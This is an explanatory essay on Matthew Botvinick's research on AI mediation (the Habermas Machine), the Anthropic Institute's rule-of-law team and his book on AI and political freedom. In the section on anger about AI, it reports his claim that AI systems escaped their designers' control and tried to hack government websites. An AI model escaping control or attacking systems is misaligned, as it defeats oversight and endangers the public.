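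A bland statement might please anyone, so the researchers tested for this by secretly leaving some members' opinions out of the drafting. Those members rated the quality of the result about the same but agreed with it less, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, so the statements did reflect the particular people in the group.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published the best-known version of this work, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, in *Science* in October 2024. They named their system after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Botvinick supervised the project with Christopher Summerfield. He was eleventh of twelve authors and one of four corresponding authors, and the paper lists him at both DeepMind and Yale Law School.

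The Habermas Machine works like a mediator who meets each side in private. For each question, a group of about five people goes through a cycle lasting roughly 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate group statements.
3. A reward model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A vote-counting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements.
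5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks the winner.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of it.
7. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the group ranks those too.

Participants then choose between the original winner and the revised one. The vote-counting rule, the Schulze method, compares statements two at a time, and a statement that beats all the others wins. Near-identical drafts can't split the vote. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), an essay with Botvinick as tenth of eleven authors, explains that rankings avoid two problems with averaging the earlier scores, which assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's and rewards people who exaggerate.

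To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each to mediate. They trained the mediators and paid them a bonus each time the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better or worse at summarizing the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

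This is a modest lead over amateurs. The test also did not let either side revise its statement after critiques, a step that seems to help. In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time.

### Changes of opinion

The team measured agreement within a group by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scores 60. After mediation the score rose by about 8 points on average, roughly the effect of one person changing sides in every five groups. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In 75 other groups, where people only read and rated each other's opinions, agreement did not change.

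This is good evidence that mediation had an effect that reading other people's views did not. The evidence that AI was essential is weaker, because opinions also converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won. The paper concludes that the process itself might be responsible for the convergence.

The system treated minorities better than one might expect, given that it was designed to win approval. In rounds where a group disagreed, the minority made up 29% of the group on average. The first statements gave the minority a weight of 0.29, measured by how closely the text matched each side's opinions, and the revised statements gave it 0.36. But opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of these rounds, and the minority in 20% to 26%.

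Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all 5,734 people in the study as a representative sample, but that is true only of the 200 who took part in a virtual citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly chosen people who deliberate on public questions. The Sortition Foundation, which organizes such assemblies, recruited these 200 to match the UK population in age, ethnicity, region and other respects. They discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions in April and May 2023.

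Agreement rose here too, and on some questions the separate groups moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no significant link between these shifts and any slant in the machine's statements. The assembly had no expert testimony, which real ones usually include, and the machine does not check facts, so a group that starts out misinformed may agree on something false.

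### Objections and replies

The most common complaint is that participants never speak to each other. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design confines people to a private space where they only produce and rate opinions. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, likewise calls for AI to strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation.

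*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* concedes that trust and empathy may suffer, and that a policy may be harder to carry out without them, but argues that people can say what they think without worrying about how others will react. It adds that AI mediation doesn't have to keep people apart. In a 2023 study, people who talked in groups with an automated moderator on a Stanford platform rated the discussions about as highly as those with human moderators. This is a stronger defense of AI mediation in general than of the Habermas Machine, whose participants don't talk to each other.

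Another objection is that people may agree on wording without agreeing on what to do. In an example that Bakker and colleagues picked at random, one participant favored lowering speed limits, citing pollution, fuel and road deaths, while two others were mostly content with the present limits. The system's statement called the limits "currently appropriate" and recommended stricter enforcement and more education about fuel and pollution. It kept some of the first participant's reasons but left out the proposal to lower the limits. Bakker and colleagues warned that someone could present such a statement as unanimous and use it to justify an unwarranted decision.

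The 2026 essay replies that common ground means less than full agreement. It covers whatever people will accept for the purposes of a discussion, and a statement could say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. That is a sensible goal, but the system's training rewarded endorsement, and a frank account of a disagreement may be less popular than a vague compromise. The essay recognizes a similar danger in large groups, where seeking endorsement could produce short, bland statements.

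Some critics think agreement is the wrong goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organized around reaching consensus. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects that deliberative approaches tend to overlook that politics is a contest for power between organized factions. The experiments can't settle this, because nothing depended on their outcome. With real stakes, people might misstate their opinions to sway the result, and the 2026 essay calls for research on how to detect or discourage that.

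The hardest objection to answer is that whoever runs a mediator can control its questions, training data and vote-counting rule. In these studies, a language model drafted the questions from examples the researchers had written, and the researchers removed any likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández sees this as letting an AI system set the political agenda. He adds that the project serves Google by making AI look socially useful, which could weaken demand for regulation. His claim about Google's motives is difficult to test, but the concern about control would apply to any operator, including a government.

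DeepMind has published the questions and the participants' ratings, which lets outsiders examine the system. The 2026 essay also suggests showing people the machine's predictions of their preferences so they can correct them. These measures would make abuse easier to notice, but the essay leaves open who should train and run a mediator. Participants may also trust a mediator for bad reasons. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued that people might see the system as objective because they misunderstand the design choices behind it.

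### Later tests and successors

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, described an "AI penalty", in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, the remaining group no longer represents the public, however fairly the system treats its members. But the study tested reactions to a description, and people might feel differently after using a system that worked well.

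The claim that AI mediation could serve very large groups is also untested. In the *Science* experiments, at most five people contributed opinions to each statement. The 2026 essay proposes dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in two more stages. Participants could check the statement at every stage, but errors and omissions could build up from one stage to the next.

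More recent projects have mostly adapted the idea, so the main results still appear to rest on DeepMind's own experiments. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that a faster mediator doesn't save participants time, since they still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It therefore has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. *Agora* (2026) instead uses AI characters based on real people's views to teach users how to find consensus themselves. This approach is closer to Botvinick's thinking in 2020, when he worried about machines that did everything for people and left them nothing to accomplish.

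## Yale Law School, Anthropic and the book on AI and political freedom

Botvinick's move into law had begun by October 2024, when the Habermas Machine paper listed Yale Law School among his affiliations. His job at DeepMind was changing too. An undated iCivics profile from before he left the company calls him both Senior Director of Research and Senior Technology and Policy Advisor, as well as a Resident Fellow at Yale.

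An automatically generated summary of his CV also lists a fellowship with DeepMind's legal team in 2024 and a start at Yale's Information Society Project, which studies law and technology, in 2025. Both details need confirmation, and if the *Science* paper is right, his connection with Yale began before 2025. Anthropic still called him a Resident Fellow in March 2026, but his current iCivics profile and his publisher both call him a Senior Fellow, so his title probably changed that year.

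### The rule-of-law team at Anthropic

Botvinick joined the Anthropic Institute along with Anton Korinek, an economist, and Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, runs the Institute. He took over three existing teams, which stress-test models, study how people use them and track their effect on the economy. Anthropic said the Institute was still developing new efforts, including research on AI and the legal system.

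Some questions in the agenda that Anthropic (2026) published for the Institute on 7 May concern the rule of law, though the agenda has no heading for it. Anthropic asks whether AI will make surveillance cheaper, more effective or both. It also asks which existing laws could apply to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and suggests that naval law on abandoned ships might help with agents that nobody is supervising.

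A job notice, Anthropic's *Member of Staff, AI & Rule of Law*, describes the team's own plans. It lists four areas of work, which may change:

- testing whether AI systems act consistently with constitutional norms, due process and the rule of law
- finding the places where AI puts new pressure on democratic institutions, and proposing remedies
- working out unsettled legal questions, such as who is liable for what an AI system does
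- developing or identifying uses of AI that help citizens, legislatures or courts

The notice describes the research as early and the team as small, and it gives no results.

The first area draws on the field of legal alignment. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. In the simplest version, a system obeys the law that would bind a person doing the same job. For example, a system marketing a product doesn't make fraudulent claims, whether or not fraud law covers software. Developers could also adapt the methods judges use to interpret unclear rules, or use legal concepts as a model for handling problems of trust and cooperation.

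The main attraction of legal alignment is legitimacy, because a democracy makes its laws through a process that citizens can watch and change, while a company writes the rules for its own models, often with little public scrutiny. Kolt and colleagues present it as a minimum standard that other methods should add to.

A government can do a great deal of harm legally, which is a problem for a team concerned with the rule of law. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, describes a case from February 2026 in which the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. A model that only obeyed the law would have had no reason to refuse a legal surveillance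 programme.

The job notice mentions due process and constitutional norms, which suggests that the team wants to test for more than legality. But someone then has to decide what those norms require. Kolt and colleagues list the method of legal interpretation among the choices a designer must make, with options such as keeping to a law's text or looking to its purpose. American judges disagree about which method to use, so a company that built one into its model would be taking a side.

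### The argument of the book

In January 2025, Botvinick gave a talk at Harvard called *Can AI Save Democracy?*, in which he considered whether AI might help to reinvigorate democracy and used the research on finding common ground as an example. He expresses more worry in his 232-page book, *AI and Political Freedom*, which Princeton University Press published on 6 October 2026. The publisher's description outlines the book's argument but doesn't give the evidence for it.

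Botvinick begins *AI and Political Freedom* (2026) by observing that concern about democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of democratic institutions, grew just as the public began to pay attention to AI safety. People worried about deepfakes and the political power of technology companies, but seldom connected these worries with the decay of institutions. Botvinick argues that AI will harm those institutions where they are already weak and will be useful to leaders who want more power than a democracy allows. He gives three ways this could happen.

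The first is unemployment. If AI puts large numbers of people out of work, they may become more receptive to authoritarian appeals. Neither the job losses nor their political effect is certain. The Institute's own agenda treats AI's effect on jobs as an open question. On the political effect, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig reported in 2021 that western Europeans more vulnerable to replacement by industrial robots were more likely to support the radical right. But Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, who studied elections in 20 advanced economies from 1870 to 2014, found that far-right parties gained after financial crises and not after ordinary recessions. So hardship alone may not be enough, and much could depend on whom people blame for it. People who vote for the radical right also don't necessarily want to end democracy.

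The second is emergency powers, which a government might abuse after a security crisis. American law already makes this fairly easy. A president can declare a national emergency alone, but Congress can end one only by passing a resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency Donald Trump declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued.

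Leaders have abused emergencies for centuries without AI, so the argument holds only if AI makes the problem worse. It could do so by causing more crises, for example through cyberattacks, or by making emergency powers more effective. A post from the Institute for Law & AI supports the second possibility, arguing that AI widens what a president can do in four areas, including emergencies and law enforcement, and also tightens the president's control over the executive branch. A president now depends on officials, who can object, delay or resign. AI systems that made decisions in their place could apply the president's preferences every time.

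The third is politicized surveillance, in which intelligence agencies use AI against a leader's opponents. Surveillance used to require many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of about 16 million, and even more informers. AI can read messages and compare records without that workforce.

This premise has the most direct evidence. Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman found in 2023 that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, argues that AI surveillance already helps authoritarianism around the world, and that American courts and lawmakers could prevent this in the United States. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, points to tools being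 developed for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, to identify people to deport. Bernard also cautions that technologies are not usually authoritarian in themselves, which fits Botvinick's argument that the danger comes from the people who use them.

The argument needs only one of the three premises, because each describes something that could damage a democracy by itself. They could also follow one another, if voters angry about lost jobs elected a leader who then used a crisis to expand surveillance. But each premise assumes that courts, legislatures and officials fail to stop the leader, so the remedy begins with them.

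### Stronger institutions and fuller participation

Botvinick wants to strengthen democratic institutions and, in the longer run, to change how democracy works by giving citizens richer and more engaging ways to take part.

Limits on emergency powers and surveillance would directly address two of his three risks, but legislators have to pass the limits before they are needed, and a president who expects to lose power under them can veto them. The third risk is unemployment, and a stronger court does nothing for someone who has lost a job. Better ways to take part in politics might reduce the appeal of a strongman, but people who have lost their income may care more about getting it back.

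More participation also brings risks. The political scientist David Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, describes how campaigners use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters, and argues that this undermines democracy. Signature requirements are supposed to show that a proposal has real support, but signatures are weaker evidence of support if AI makes them easy to collect.

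Citizens' assemblies avoid that problem because no one has to collect signatures for them. The Knight First Amendment Institute is wary of them for another reason. It says it is "no accident" that people who discuss AI and democracy so often begin with deliberation among randomly chosen citizens, because the idea suits engineers, who like efficient ways of combining opinions that people already hold. This criticism is of the field in general and doesn't mean that assemblies fail, but it is a reason to try forms of participation that engineers find less natural, such as parties, unions and local campaigns.

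### Whether AI suits autocrats

Botvinick's warning depends on AI being useful to an authoritarian leader. In April 2026, the *Journal of Democracy* published the opposing argument, that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool for such leaders.

One weakness scholars have studied is bad information. People who fear punishment hide what they think, so a repressive government trains its AI on data that leaves out what it most wants to know. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "digital dictator's dilemma". Using data on censorship in China, he found that AI censored less accurately when there had already been more censorship and repression, and that more data did not easily fix the problem.

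This is a good argument about established dictatorships, but it applies less to a democracy in decline. Its citizens have spent years writing freely online, so a new autocrat would begin with honest data. By the time people had learned to hide their views, the leader might already control the courts and the elections. Facial recognition also largely avoids the problem, because a camera can identify someone at a protest without any data on their beliefs. And surveillance can frighten people even when it is inaccurate.

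Farrell, Newman and Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that AI could give dictators a false picture of their own societies, which would make them more dangerous.

Another weakness is that a government may depend on companies that can refuse to cooperate, as Anthropic did. According to the Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals* (2026), a federal judge ruled on 27 August that the Trump administration had violated the company's constitutional rights. But a government can look for a more willing supplier, and Anthropic's victory depended on a court independent enough to rule against the president. If courts lose that independence, a company's refusal will protect people much less. The weaknesses of AI make permanent control less certain, but they offer little protection during the early stages of decline that worry Botvinick.

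### Anger about AI

On 2 December 2026 the French journal Le Grand Continent published an essay by Botvinick with a title that means "AI populism and the hyper-authoritarian spiral". According to a footnote, he was writing in a personal capacity.

In *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire* (2026), Botvinick welcomes the American public's new interest in AI safety, which he thinks was overdue. He writes that AI systems have escaped their designers' control and tried to hack government websites, and that they are exposing security flaws that criminal networks are getting ready to exploit. He calls for urgent federal legislation so that companies don't compete by cutting back on safety.

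Public concern could help bring this about, but he fears that much of it is turning into indignation. People attack symbols such as data centres, or the executives of AI companies, instead of making considered demands about the most critical problems. He says the dominant theme of the campaign for the November midterm elections was that a few corrupt oligarchs had captured the government and were imposing their will on "real Americans". His clearest example is a meeting in Washington on 15 September, where the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon spoke one after the other.

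The journal's introduction warns that people who ask whether they can control the machines may forget to ask how to control those who will use the machines to govern them. Its summary adds that anger against AI could bring to power people who would use AI for domination. This extends the book's point about unemployment, since AI itself becomes the grievance that an authoritarian leader can exploit.

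Anger and considered demands may not be opposed. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the Washington meeting, campaigns for specific limits on AI, so both were present there. Complaints about data centres can also be practical, and Anthropic itself lists protection for electricity customers among its policy priorities.

Holdo (2026) makes a case for disruption in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, writing sympathetically about Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher and the first person sentenced to jail for protesting against AI. Kaufmyn helped organize a blockade of OpenAI's entrance and refused to leave when the police broke it up. She said she wanted to "sound the alarm". Botvinick is glad that the public is alarmed, and protests like this may be part of the reason it is. Holdo was not replying to him, but the two seem to disagree about whether a movement can be angry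 and still get good laws passed.

Botvinick's fear is most convincing when applied to how politicians use anger. A politician can win votes by blocking a data centre or denouncing an executive, without passing any rule that makes AI safer. The test of whether he is right is what Congress does after an election in which so many candidates campaigned on AI.

### Working for an AI company

Botvinick's employer, Anthropic, has a stake in much of this. His essay asks the public to be less angry at AI executives, and he works for some of them. He argues for federal legislation, as does Anthropic. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects to the terms of an AI safety bill and quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs confirming that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices.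 Anthropic has also given money to Public First Action, an advocacy group, to draw attention to AI policy. So Botvinick's support for regulation is not evidence that he is independent of the company.

University presses often take most of a year to turn a manuscript into a book, so he probably wrote most of it before he joined Anthropic in March 2026, but he was working for Google then. He was already interested in the subject in 2019, when he talked about using AI to help people make decisions without coercion.

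The three dangers in the publisher's description of Botvinick's book come from political leaders and the state. Companies can also hold unchecked power, a problem that two works on Anthropic raise. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, argue that when Anthropic calls its guidelines for Claude a "constitution", it risks obscuring who holds power over the model and who is accountable for it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that this constitution played no part in the dispute with the Department of Defense, where the limits came from a contract. Neither criticism is aimed at Botvinick, but if the rule of law means that those who hold power must answer to the law, his team will have to apply that standard to Anthropic as well.

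Anthropic answers that insiders can see things outsiders can't. It says the Institute will use that access to report candidly on what the company learns, and that the results will influence the company's decisions. The access is a real advantage, since outside researchers cannot easily study a model before its release. But because the Institute is inside Anthropic, the company can decide what the Institute sees and whether it publishes.

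Readers can judge the book's claims about unemployment, emergency powers and surveillance from public evidence, regardless of Botvinick's ties to Anthropic, and people outside the industry have given similar warnings. *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship*, in Tech Policy Press, includes a warning from a former European Commission official who helped investigate mass surveillance after Edward Snowden's disclosures. Botvinick's independence will matter more when his team reports on Claude, because outsiders may not be able to repeat the tests. The team could earn trust by letting other researchers check its methods and publishing results that embarrass the company.
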